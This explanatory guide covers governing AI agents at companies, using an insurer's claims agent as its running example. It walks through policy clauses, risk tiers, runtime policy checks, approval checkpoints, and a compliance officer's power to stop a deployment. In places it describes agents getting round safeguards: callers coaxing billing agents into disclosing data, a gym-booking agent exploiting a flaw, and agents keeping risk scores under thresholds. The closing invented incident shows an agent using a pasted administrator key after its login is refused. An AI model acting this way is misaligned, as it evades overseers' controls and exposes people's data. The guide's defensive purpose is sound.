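A deployment policy sets out which agents a company may use and on what terms. Its first clause, on scope, should cover agents even if the company did not buy them as agents. The insurer might include any software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions in its systems, whether staff built it, the company bought it or a supplier added it to an existing product. Galvin warns that a policy written for chatbots will not govern an agent that places trades or sends emails.

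The policy should then require an inventory, meaning a register of every agent in use. The FSB found that some large banks keep one in dedicated software, while some banks with fewer AI systems use spreadsheets. Typical entries cover an agent's purpose, tools, dependencies, risk rating, approvals and the people responsible. The entry for the claims agent might include the following:

| Item | Entry |
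|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess and pay home insurance claims for water damage |
| Owner | Head of home claims |
| Model | Name, version and supplier |
| Tools | Read policies, update claim records, send payments, email claimants |
| Approval | A person approves any claim totalling more than $5,000, however many payments it involves |
| Forbidden | Refusing a claim; changing a claimant's bank details |
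| Depends on | Repair-cost database; payment system |
| Next review | In six months, or before any change of model, tools or instructions |

Compiling the inventory is harder than designing it. In an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of organisations had unknown agents running in their systems, according to Digidai's *When Digital Workers Keep Their Old Badges* (2026). General counsel at a discussion described in The Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026) also found an inventory difficult, and perhaps impossible, to complete. Some agents come inside vendors' products, and enthusiastic employees build others without telling anyone. Besides sending round a form, compliance staff therefore need to compare the inventory with the company's list of software logins and with what it pays suppliers for.

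Each agent needs one named owner. According to Debevoise's *AI and Board Oversight* (2025), large AI projects often involve several senior people. Each may assume that another is monitoring the agent. GRC Report's rule is "No owner, no deployment". The owner should have the authority to restrict the agent or switch it off. If the owner leaves the company, the agent should stop until somebody else takes over.

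The clause on permitted and forbidden uses should be specific enough to check. An auditor can test whether an agent has broken a rule against refusing claims, but can do little with "use the agent responsibly". The FSB suggests that boards might prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests requiring human approval for actions that could cause irreversible harm or fall outside the agent's assigned work. A separate clause sets out which AI tools staff may use, for what work, and who can add tools to the list.

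Data rules specify what an agent may read and what may leave the company. Bloomberg Law (2026) gives the example of an intern who uses an internal AI tool to search for trade secrets or hiring data. The tool may reveal files the intern has no right to see, so it should check the intern's permissions as well as its own. Agents make this harder because, as Galvin points out, a task with many steps can send sensitive information outside the company a little at a time.

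The FSB recommends that vendor contracts include rights to audit the supplier and obtain information, along with provisions on data security, continuity and ending the contract. The general counsel also valued indemnities, by which a supplier agrees to cover certain losses. A buyer may not be able to negotiate everything. Sarah Murphy, a lawyer quoted by Mondaq, notes that one product can rely on several companies' models, which may mean hundreds of legal terms that change at short notice. She advises deciding at the start on a few terms that are non-negotiable. The insurer should probably make advance notice of any change to the model one of them.

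Galvin thinks annual training modules are inadequate for a technology that changes monthly, and would provide live training with each new agent. The clerk who approves the claims agent's payments should practise on examples that the agent got wrong. Compliance staff and auditors need their own training on topics such as how a model's performance can deteriorate.

The records clause should require enough records for an investigator to reconstruct what happened. The FSB suggests recording successive versions of the agent's instructions, the tools and data it used, and the main steps it took. The company should also keep its risk assessment and test results from before launch. Mayer Brown warns that without such documents a company may appear to have considered the risks only after the incident.

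Teams will sometimes ask for exceptions. For example, the head of claims may want to raise the payment limit when a storm brings in ten times the usual number of claims. The policy should require a written reason, approval from someone outside the team that wants the exception, and an end date. The old limit should return automatically on that date, because few people will remember to restore it.

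The last clause covers review after a change. Agents' actions and capabilities can change, especially if they receive new tools or prompts, according to the final FSB guidance quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Before a new model version goes live, the insurer should repeat its earlier tests and compare the results, keeping the old version available if the supplier allows it. The clause should also cover retirement, when someone has to cancel the agent's logins. Only 21% of the organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

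### Insiders who use agents to commit or hide wrongdoing

A case at the investment firm Two Sigma shows how much damage an insider can do by altering an automated system. Risk Management Magazine's *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (2026) describes an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, which found that many employees could change the settings of live trading models without approval. The firm identified the problem in 2019 but did not fix it for years, despite warnings from staff. Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made unauthorised changes to 14 models. Some funds gained more than $400 million as a result, while others fell short by about $165 million, which the firm repaid.

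Someone who can edit an AI agent's instructions has a similar opportunity. Nobody should change an agent's instructions, limits or permissions alone, and employees should be as responsible for what they tell an agent to do as for what they do themselves. Compliance can check for unauthorised changes by regularly comparing the agent's settings with the version the company approved. Logs should record who gave each instruction, and neither that person nor the agent should be able to edit them.

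Agents may also make wrongdoing easier to hide. A manager who wanted to backdate forty inspection reports would once have needed help from clerks, any of whom might have called the compliance hotline. An agent might do it in a minute with no human witness. Compliance staff should therefore search the logs for instructions to alter or delete records, particularly those given just before an audit. The logs could also help to show what a person knew or intended, which many offences depend on.

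People may notice an agent doing something odd, so the company's hotline should accept concerns about agents. The company must not discourage people from using the hotline or going to the authorities. The SEC alleged that Two Sigma would not give departing employees severance pay unless they stated that they had not complained to the government.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

Employees who use AI tools without permission usually want to finish their work faster. A claims handler might paste medical reports into a personal chatbot account to summarise them. Connecting an unapproved agent to the company's email or customer database is worse, because the agent can then act in those systems as well as read them.

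Debevoise's *One of the Biggest AI Risks Is Not Letting Employees Use AI* (2025) argues that banning AI tools can backfire. When financial firms banned text messaging for business, employees texted anyway, where the firms could not supervise them. A ban on AI meeting tools could likewise lead people to record meetings on their own phones. Galvin makes the same argument from companies' experience with personal devices and cloud services. Both arguments rely on analogies with older technology, but they seem plausible, especially where the approved tool is much worse than the one on an employee's phone.

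The argument is weaker for agents that need access to company systems. An insurer can't easily see what employees type into their own phones, but it controls access to its claims database. Under a sensible rule, staff could use a reasonably good set of approved tools and request others, with an answer within days, but could not connect anything else to company systems. The company can check compliance by reviewing which outside services have permission to access its accounts and by monitoring network traffic. An agent that operates an employee's browser is harder to find because it uses the employee's login. The best clue may be more activity than a person could plausibly produce, such as a claims handler's account opening 300 files during lunch.

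It also helps to treat employees who admit to using an unapproved tool more leniently than those who conceal it. The company may need to find out quickly what data the tool has received, and the employee may be the only person who knows.

### Customers who abuse a company's AI product

Outsiders can misuse an agent that the company has deployed to serve them. A practitioner wrote in Reworked of seeing billing agents disclose Social Security numbers after people simply questioned them in several different ways. The insurer's agent might face a caller who claims to be a policyholder's spouse, then a lawyer, then a colleague from head office.

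Mayer Brown recommends terms of use and an acceptable-use policy for outside users. The insurer's terms could forbid attempts to obtain other people's data or manipulate the agent, and allow the insurer to close the accounts of those who try. To enforce the terms, the insurer can look for customers who reword a refused request, and have its own testers try the same thing before launch and after each update.

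Such terms give the insurer grounds to act against an abuser, but they won't deter a fraudster using a false name. The insurer also can't train or interview this person as it could an employee, or do due diligence on them as it could on a supplier. Limiting what the agent can retrieve protects against this kind of misuse better than any written rule. If the agent can open only the file of a customer whose identity the insurer has verified, a stranger who persuades it to break its instructions still won't get anyone else's data.

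## The case for setting each agent's freedom by what it could damage

A company that restricts a claims agent's login to one customer's file is setting the agent's freedom by what it could damage. People who favour this approach want companies to ask, for each action an agent could take, how bad the result could be and whether anyone could undo it. They would let the agent act alone only where a mistake would do little lasting harm, and have software block any other action or hold it until a person approves.

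The best argument for this approach is that a company can list an agent's tools and permissions but can't foresee everything the agent will do with them. An agent with no access to the payment system can't pay the wrong person, so the company doesn't have to predict whether misuse, misalignment or error would cause a wrong payment.

IMDA's framework for AI agents sets out this approach in detail. The regulator first issued it in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Version 1.5, issued in May, draws on comments from more than 60 companies. More changes are likely, because Singapore's government is reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to agents' greater autonomy (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

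### Scoring impact and likelihood

IMDA's full list of factors, applied to an insurer, looks roughly like this:

| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Tolerance for error | Summarising internal meetings | Paying claims |
| Impact | Sensitive data | Public repair prices | Medical reports, especially if the agent remembers them between sessions |
| Impact | Access to outside systems | None | Sends data to a repair firm's system |
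| Impact | Scope of actions | Reads one database | Changes records, or operates a whole computer |
| Impact | Reversibility | Rebooks an inspection | Agrees a settlement |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a fixed procedure | Chooses every step |
| Likelihood | Complexity of the task | Finds a date on a form | Applies a subtle policy on sharing data |
| Likelihood | Exposure to outside content | Internal documents | Invoices and web pages from strangers |
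| Likelihood | Who runs the agent | The insurer, with full visibility | A vendor that reveals little |
| Likelihood | Complexity of the system | One agent working in sequence | Several agents passing work to one another |

Outside systems appear under both headings because the agent may leak data to them or overload them with requests, and may also pick up hostile instructions from them. IMDA therefore suggests tracing how untrusted data could move through the system. For the claims agent, the concern is that untrusted data in a stranger's invoice could reach the payment system.

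The framework gives no formula for combining the factors, and an average would be a poor choice. Suppose the insurer scores each impact factor from 1 to 5. An agent that scores 1 on four of them and 5 on reversibility averages 1.8, which makes it look harmless. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) addresses this problem by adding "hard blocks" to a readiness score. Missing evidence or certain defects, such as a critical safety failure, stop a release however good the other scores are. Bousetouane works for the company behind the score, but other companies can apply the principle without using its product. The simplest way is to base the risk tier on the highest impact score.

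Some tasks will turn out not to need an agent, and IMDA notes that a fixed workflow may serve them better. For the rest, some risk will remain after the company has applied every limit, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

### How two companies sort their agents

The framework includes case studies in which companies describe their own use of agents. The two below give no figures for errors or incidents, so they show how a company might organise the work but not how well it turned out.

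Dayos, an automation company, replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent. Before the launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Resolve the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
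| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

The percentages count tickets and are a poor guide to where the risk lies. The first tier also depends on some debatable judgements. Dayos regards all of it as fully reversible, but if the agent gives a stranger access to a confidential folder, revoking the access later won't undo what the stranger has already read. The user confirms the agent's solution, which is a good way to check that a password works but doesn't reveal whether the user is an impostor. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets "biweekly". If that means every two weeks, a fault could continue that long before anyone looked.

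The agent also reads and classifies each ticket, so misclassifying one could give it more freedom than Dayos intended. A login without permission to release software or change security settings would limit the damage from such a mistake.

MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, based partly on what an agent may do, what data it can use and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Higher levels require a review by the company's systems architects and, where appropriate, testing. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels. It is building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and it won't allow that much autonomy until the software is in place. By default, agents that come inside a vendor's product must stay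 within it.

Dayos's method is more fine-grained because it can give one agent different amounts of freedom for different requests. MSD's method is probably easier to run in a large company, where nobody could score every action of every agent. An insurer could use levels to decide how much scrutiny each new agent needs before launch, then sort the actions of only the few agents that can do serious damage.

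### Limits in software and instructions in prompts

IMDA prefers to limit an agent with software restrictions, which apply the same way every time, rather than with instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. If a coding agent doesn't need to search the web, the company should withhold the search tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. If a task's steps have a set order, the company should build that order into the workflow.

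Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes in the framework how it limits its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director specifies which employees' records the agent may use and sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware holds the salaries and account numbers, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware checks every action and blocks any that exceed the limits. Somebody who gained control of the agent might still cause a wrong payment below the ceiling, but couldn't get bank account numbers from it, because it never receives them.

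Medeiros, Roosa and Tang (2026), lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, go further in *How to approach governance of AI agents*. They want ordinary code to define an agent's workflow in advance and control its use of tools, because nobody can fully control what an AI model will produce. They compare such code to the systems on modern aircraft that prevent a pilot from stalling the plane. This would make agents more predictable, but a company that fixes every step is paying extra for ordinary automation. Strict control seems right when an agent pays insurance claims. When it investigates an unusual claim, the insurer might let it read widely and choose its own steps, but give it no power to pay.

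Software that checks agents' actions against formal rules can greatly improve compliance. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that one such system, PCAS, raised agents' compliance with policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models. But the result depends on where the check takes place. *ActPlane* (2026) compared several methods on the same 190 records of agents at work. Three that check individual tool calls detected only 34–40% of violations, while ActPlane, which enforces rules in the operating system, detected 77.2%. A likely reason is that an agent that can run its own code can reach a forbidden file in many ways, and a filter on tool calls covers only some of them. Because even ActPlane missed more than a fifth of the violations, IMDA's advice to attempt forbidden actions before launch, to see whether the restrictions work, is worth following for any limit that matters.

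Software can also enforce the wrong rule perfectly. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), no complete method yet exists for turning plain-language policies into formal rules and verifying that the two agree. A programmer can easily block payments to bank accounts that a claimant added yesterday, but "treat vulnerable customers with care" is much harder to program because someone has to decide who counts as vulnerable and what the agent should do differently. IMDA accepts that a second AI model may be the best check on harms that fixed rules can't define, such as offensive content, and advises adding monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

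Compliance officers can contribute here without writing code. Medeiros and colleagues suggest asking what the system may do, what it may not do, and how it enforces the answers. The last question is especially useful because it distinguishes actions the agent has only been told not to take from those its login doesn't allow.

### Designing an approval checkpoint

Some agents need to be able to do dangerous things. IMDA suggests approval checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database unrelated to the task. Users may also set their own checkpoints, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

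An agent's request for approval should be short and make the risk clear. A clerk can judge "Pay $9,000 to an account added yesterday; the policy may exclude this damage" more easily than twenty pages of logs. For a complicated task, letting the person edit the agent's plan may be better than offering only yes or no. For high-risk actions, the company can require the person to write down a reason for their decision.

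Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, shows how a company might limit the number of approval requests. The agent can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. A permanent permission spares the user many repeated approvals, but it also covers situations the user never considered. Tencent therefore monitors commands and can ask again if one looks suspicious, such as a routine request for a web page with an extra instruction attached.

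IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take, to detect those who have stopped paying attention. A reviewer who approves 400 payments in an hour without changing any is probably not reading them. Keeping a person involved can also create problems. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to generate 8,356 scenarios of workplace agents going wrong and asked 45 workers to assess a sample. In many of the scenarios where agents assist people, workers gradually lost their skills and their ability to oversee the agent. These risks are imagined, but the workers generally found them plausible.

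IMDA's framework recommends denying an action by default if the approval system fails, the reviewer is unreachable, or the agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval rule. Otherwise an outage, or an attacker who causes one, could let the agent act without approval. For the claims agent, denial means a payment waits until Monday. That may be hard on a family with a flooded kitchen, so the insurer should have somebody who can make urgent payments by hand. Denial is less obviously safe for an agent whose job is to prevent harm, such as one that freezes stolen bank cards. A company should decide before launch what each agent's safe state is.

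### Gradual rollout

IMDA also recommends introducing an agent gradually, by limiting who uses it, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, applied all three limits when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first, only its own staff could use them, on non-critical systems and without connections to outside tools. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and tested a safer way to connect outside tools. When IMDA published the case, GovTech was starting to extend access to other agencies and planned to add outside contractors later.

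A small rollout is better at limiting the damage from a fault than at revealing it. If a problem affects one claim in 1,000, a trial of 200 claims has about an 82% chance of missing it. The insurer should therefore keep its limits in place even if the trial goes well, then relax them one at a time.

### Rules about sequences of actions

IMDA's chief executive presented a new testing guide in October and described, as one example, an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have passed the agent. The guide emphasises examining an agent's actions throughout a task as well as the final output, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

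Ordinary permissions have a similar weakness, because they usually cover one action at a time. The claims agent needs to read medical reports for injury claims and to email repair firms. Both permissions are reasonable, but together they allow it to send a medical report to a builder.

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) propose a formal policy that evaluates each action before an agent takes it. The policy takes as input the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed action and a shared record of what the company's other agents have done. It outputs a number between 0 and 1 that should represent the probability that the action would break the rule. In these terms, ordinary access control is a policy that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. A prompt is not a policy, because it makes bad sequences of actions less likely but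 can't stop them.

Suppose the insurer rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 5, with medical reports at 4 and repair estimates at 1. Under one of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the score for an email to an outsider is the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has encountered during the task, divided by the maximum rating of 5. If the agent has read only the estimate, its email to the builder scores 1/5 = 0.2, and the insurer might allow it. If the agent has also read a medical report, the same email scores 4/5 = 0.8, and the insurer might block it or ask a person to check it.

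When several policies apply, their scores combine like this:

combined score = 1 − (1 − first score) × (1 − second score) × …

Ten policies that each score 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.40, so a company with many policies could block actions that are not dangerous under any single policy. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running new policies without enforcement, recording what they would have blocked, and switching on enforcement later. They also think compliance officers could write most policies by filling in templates, such as "this type of agent needs approval before this type of action".

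Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system on a similar principle in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The system records which earlier documents and messages may have influenced an action, and blocks an external email if both untrusted content and confidential data may have influenced it. On a standard set of tests with hidden malicious instructions, it stopped attacks about as well as an existing method for controlling the flow of information, and let agents complete substantially more of their tasks. Its guarantee holds only if the policy correctly expresses what the company wants.

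### The claims agent under this approach

Suppose the claims agent performs 10,000 actions a day. The insurer might sort them as follows, with invented figures:

| Action | Number a day | If it goes wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a policy or claim file | 5,500 | Little harm by itself | No approval; access only to the current claim |
| Update a claim record | 1,000 | About $200 to correct; the old version remains | No approval; staff check a sample |
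| Pay a claim of up to $5,000 | 500 | $1,200 on average, sometimes recoverable | No approval; limit on the daily total |
| Pay a larger claim | 200 | $50,000 | Approval |
| Write freely to someone outside | 2,800 | Up to $50,000 if it discloses a medical file | Approval |
| Delete a file or change bank details | 0 | Possibly irreversible | The agent has no such tool |

To decide which actions deserve a person's time, the insurer can compare the cost of a review with the loss it prevents on average. Review pays when:

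chance of error × share of errors caught × loss > cost of review

If an agent gets 0.1% of actions wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, reviewing an action that could lose $50,000 saves 0.1% × 50% × $50,000 = $25 on average. That is well above the cost of the review if each one costs $2, including the delay. For a record that costs $200 to correct, a review saves only $0.10. Reviews break even at a potential loss of $4,000, so a checkpoint at $5,000 is about right under these assumptions.

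The calculation also shows why the insurer shouldn't review every action. At 30 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 actions would take 83 hours a day, or the full working day of about twelve people. Reviewing only the 3,000 in the two approval rows would take 25 hours, most of it spent on emails. If a technical limit restricted 2,000 of those emails to fixed templates that software fills in from the customer's own file, they would no longer need approval, and the remaining 1,000 reviews would take just over eight hours.

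### Where the approach fails

The chance of error is usually a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If the agent gets 1% of actions wrong instead of 0.1%, reviewing an average small payment saves $6 instead of $0.60, and the insurer should review all 500. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the insurer would need about 3,000 tests in a row without an error. Even then, the tests would have to resemble real claims, and fraudsters will look for kinds of claims the tests didn't cover. The formal version has the same problem. Kaptein and colleagues call the lack of reliable probabilities their central open problem, and Kyvvu's software treats its scores as measures of severity for now. It therefore seems safer to set the tier by severity and to use likelihood estimates mainly to decide how many of the low-severity actions to check.

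Averages also work badly for losses that a company could not survive. Suppose each of the agent's 10,000 daily actions had a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying records worth $500 million to the insurer. If review catches half of the errors, the formula gives a benefit of $25 per review, the same as for the $50,000 mistakes. But the insurer could absorb many $50,000 mistakes. Without review, it would have about a 31% chance of losing the records within a year, and reviewing every action would only cut that to about 17%. The sensible response is to make the loss impossible, for instance by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach. If the company can't do that, it has to decide whether to use the agent at all, and it matters a great deal who makes that decision.

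Small actions can also add up to a large loss. The agent could pay 500 claims of $4,900 in a day without needing approval for any of them, and spend $2.45 million. A daily limit near the normal total of $600,000 would prevent this. *POLAR* (2026) describes a more general method, which looks for a way to reverse or compensate for each action in a sequence, keeps a running total of the loss that would remain, and also uses a hard stop. Cumulative harm is harder to monitor when it isn't financial, as with slightly unfair decisions or small disclosures of data. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour may drift while every step scores below the threshold, and that an agent that can see its scores might learn to keep them there.

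The tiers also depend on beliefs about which actions people can undo, and these beliefs are often wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that a company can always roll back an agent's memory but only some of its effects on the world. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of any file or database before the agent changes it, which makes many local mistakes reversible. It acknowledges that this can't recall an email or undo a change in another company's system, and recommends human approval for such actions.

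Even local changes can be harder to reverse than they look. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: there must be a full record of that state, whoever restores it must already have the authority and access to do so, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents use, and one of the two researchers then re-rated a sample with help from an AI system. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 classed the tool's actions as harder to undo. This wasn't an independent test of either set, but it suggests that two careful people could easily put the same action in different tiers.

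In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased changes that somebody else had made since. At the insurer, a clerk who restored Monday's claim records on Wednesday to remove the agent's mistakes could delete two days of colleagues' work. Their software treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible, which is a good default for a company as well. Before the insurer moves an action to a lower tier, it should have someone perform the action wrongly on a test system and try to undo it.

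## The case for an independent officer who can stop a deployment

An insurer can put every action of its claims agent in the right tier and then, a week before launch, move one to a lower tier because the approval checkpoint makes the agent too slow. People who favour an independent officer expect this to happen often. They think a risk assessment matters only if someone outside the product team has stop authority, the right to refuse the launch or suspend the agent later without the team's consent.

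Supporters' main argument is about incentives. Suppose a new agent would earn an insurer $2 million but has a 2% chance of causing a $200 million loss. The expected loss is $4 million, so the insurer shouldn't launch it. But the head of the product has a 98% chance of a bonus and a 2% chance of losing their job. Even an honest person in that position will tend to find the optimistic arguments convincing.

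### The three lines model

Many companies already divide risk work in a way that could include such an officer. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes this division, known as the three lines model, and applies it to AI developers. The first line is the business, which provides the product and manages its risks. The second line consists of specialists, such as risk managers and compliance staff, who advise the business, monitor it and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the first two and reports to the board.

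At the insurer, the head of home claims and the engineers who built the agent are responsible for the risk of a wrong payment. Compliance asks whether they have limited the agent properly, and an auditor later checks, among other things, whether compliance did this. At an AI developer, Schuett would make the researcher who leads a project responsible for its risks at the lowest level, with one executive ultimately responsible for them all.

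Internal audit matters because outside directors work part-time and rely heavily on the executives they oversee for information. Schuett argues that these directors need an independent ally inside the company. In 2022, most big technology companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society. AI research labs usually had no internal audit team.

There is little evidence that the three lines model works. Schuett cites a 2021 survey in which 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their organisation used the model, but found no good study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence is a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which covers only internal audit. In it, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units did, but an audit may lower perceived risk without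 lowering actual risk.

Critics of the model say that second-line staff are too close to the people earning the profits, lack the skills to challenge them, and see only what those people choose to show. The authority to stop a deployment doesn't solve these problems by itself. Even an officer with an absolute veto could fail to find a reason to use it if they learn about an agent only from the product team's slides.

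The power to stop a deployment is also hard to place in the three lines of defense model. Schuett puts a compliance team in the second line only if it has no power to decide, and in the first line if it is responsible for ensuring compliance. An officer who approves every launch shares responsibility for the risk, and may find it hard to admit later that a launch was a mistake. The insurer can reduce this problem by letting the officer refuse or suspend a launch but never order one. The head of home claims would remain responsible for any agent the officer allowed. Internal audit could review the officer's decisions, including decisions not to act.

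### The officer's mandate

For the claims agent, the insurer might divide decisions like this:

| Matter | Who decides | The compliance officer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Launching without a required test, assessment or owner | Compliance officer | Refuses until the evidence exists |
| Whether a planned use would break the law | Compliance officer, with legal advice | Refuses or sets conditions |
| Lowering a risk tier or granting an exception | Compliance officer, at the product owner's request | Gives or withholds consent |
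| Suspending a running agent | Compliance officer or engineer on duty, each acting alone | Needs nobody's consent |
| Restarting after a serious incident | Compliance officer and head of security | Must agree |
| Which claims to automate, and how quickly | Product owner | Challenges, and can take a disagreement to the board |
| Choice of model, design of tests and permissions | Engineers | Asks for evidence that the limits work |

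Someone has to be able to overrule the officer. An officer takes the blame when an agent does harm and gets little credit when one saves money, so a cautious officer will probably refuse too much. The insurer could require written reasons within two working days and allow an appeal, with the agent staying off in the meantime. If the chief executive alone can overrule the officer, the stop amounts to a delay and a written record of the decision. That is still useful, because few executives want to sign an override. The stop is much firmer if only the board, or a committee of outside directors, can lift it.

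The officer therefore needs to reach those directors without going through the chief executive. Regular private meetings help, as does the right to call the chair in an emergency. The board should also control the officer's pay and dismissal. EU data protection law offers a model. A company's data protection officer reports to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. A determined company can usually find another reason to dismiss the officer, so the board should hear the officer's account before it votes.

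An officer with the power to stop a deployment also takes on more personal risk. Delaware's duty of oversight applies to officers as well as directors, and American regulators sometimes penalise compliance officers personally, usually for taking part in misconduct, misleading investigators or largely failing to do the job. The US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, for example, pursued Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram. In 2017 Haider agreed to pay $250,000 and accept a three-year ban on compliance work at money transmitters, and he admitted failing to cut off particular outlets despite strong signs that they were complicit in fraud.

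An officer with stop authority over AI agents could face a similar accusation. The company can pay for insurance and legal costs, and should state in writing what the officer is not responsible for, such as the quality of the model. Otherwise the officer may seem responsible for everything an agent does, because they could have switched it off. That would make the job hard to fill and encourage whoever took it to refuse almost everything.

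### Whether compliance staff are the right people

Some compliance officers feel that prosecutors have given them a job they didn't ask for. Nicodemus, editor-in-chief of the trade publication Compliance Week, wrote that the Justice Department's 2024 questions about AI appeared to make compliance teams responsible for the technology's safe use. According to Nicodemus, many in the field think the department wanted to show what it expects because Congress seemed reluctant to pass a law.

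The complaint is partly fair, but prosecutors assess the whole company, whose engineers can answer most of the questions. The lack of expertise is a more serious problem, and surveys of compliance officers give some evidence of how common it is.

Much of the job requires less technical knowledge than it might seem. If nobody has tried the agent's forbidden actions on a test system, an officer can refuse the launch without understanding why the model behaves as it does. But bad evidence is much harder to notice than missing evidence. A team that wants to launch could hand over a 40-page test report that leaves out the one permission that matters. The officer therefore needs direct access to the agent's logs and permissions, and at least one engineer who works for compliance and not for the product team.

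If compliance can't get that help, another independent executive may be a better choice. Schuett would make the chief risk officer accountable for the risk management process, and would add AI to an existing team's duties because a separate AI team could blur responsibility. A bank with a strong risk department should probably give its chief risk officer the authority to stop a deployment. At an insurer whose risk staff mostly study storms, the head of security may know more about agents, but shouldn't have that authority if they report to the executive in charge of building the agents.

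### Escalation step by step

Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority under set triggers and time limits. The triggers should be things that software can detect or a tired clerk can recognise. "Serious concerns about the agent" is too vague, because people will disagree about what is serious. The insurer might start with these:

| Trigger | What software does at once | Time to show that it is a false alarm | If nobody does |
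|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a login or key that nobody gave it | Blocks payments and outside email | 15 minutes | Suspend the agent |
| It tries to delete logs or widen its own permissions | Suspends the agent | None | The agent stays off |
| Payments reach twice the normal daily total | Holds further payments | 1 hour | Hold them until staff have reviewed the day's claims |
| Staff find the same mistake in three claims | Nothing | 4 hours | Require approval for that type of claim |

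An alarm should go to both the engineer and the compliance officer on duty. Either of them alone can suspend the agent, but both must agree to dismiss the alarm, which makes it easier to stop the agent than to keep it running.

The time limits are necessary because people in the middle of an investigation nearly always want another half hour. Suppose suspending the claims agent overnight costs $3,000 in overtime and delays, while letting a real problem run until morning costs $500,000 on average. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 3,000 / 500,000 = 0.6%, so the insurer should suspend the agent even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. But people who receive 99 false alarms may stop answering them, so the insurer also needs to keep improving its triggers.

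The officer must be able to carry out a suspension as well as order one. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) distinguishes the formal right to give a command from the probability that anyone will obey it. An officer who has to ask the product team to switch off its own agent may have only the formal right. The insurer should give the duty officer a control that cancels the agent's logins, and test it every few months.

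After a suspension, someone should preserve the evidence before anyone makes repairs, including the logs, the agent's instructions and memory, the model version, and any outside messages the agent had read. Engineers will understandably want to fix the fault quickly, but restarting the agent with a clean memory could erase evidence of why it acted as it did.

The procedure also needs a list of people to notify, with deadlines. If customer data leaks, the insurer might tell its lawyers and chief executive within an hour and the board's risk committee the same day. The law sets separate deadlines for notifying regulators and customers. The insurer should also inform the model's developer, because the same fault may affect the developer's other customers.

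Someone other than the product owner should approve restarting the agent, since the owner loses money every hour it is off. That person should see an explanation of what caused the incident, the result of replaying it with the fix in place, and a plan for restoring the agent's permissions gradually. If nobody can find the cause, the approver might restart the agent with fewer permissions or leave it off.

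OpenAI uses a similar time limit in its own research. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

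### An invented incident

It is a Sunday evening at the insurer, two days after a storm.

- **21:12.** The claims agent needs an old repair invoice, but the document archive rejects its login. In the notes on the claim, the agent finds an administrator's key that an engineer pasted there months ago. It uses the key, and the archive opens.
- **21:13.** The agent attaches the invoice to a routine email to a repair firm. The same file contains a claimant's medical report.
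- **21:14.** Monitoring software detects that the agent is using an administrator's key. It blocks payments and outside email, and pages the duty engineer and the duty compliance officer.
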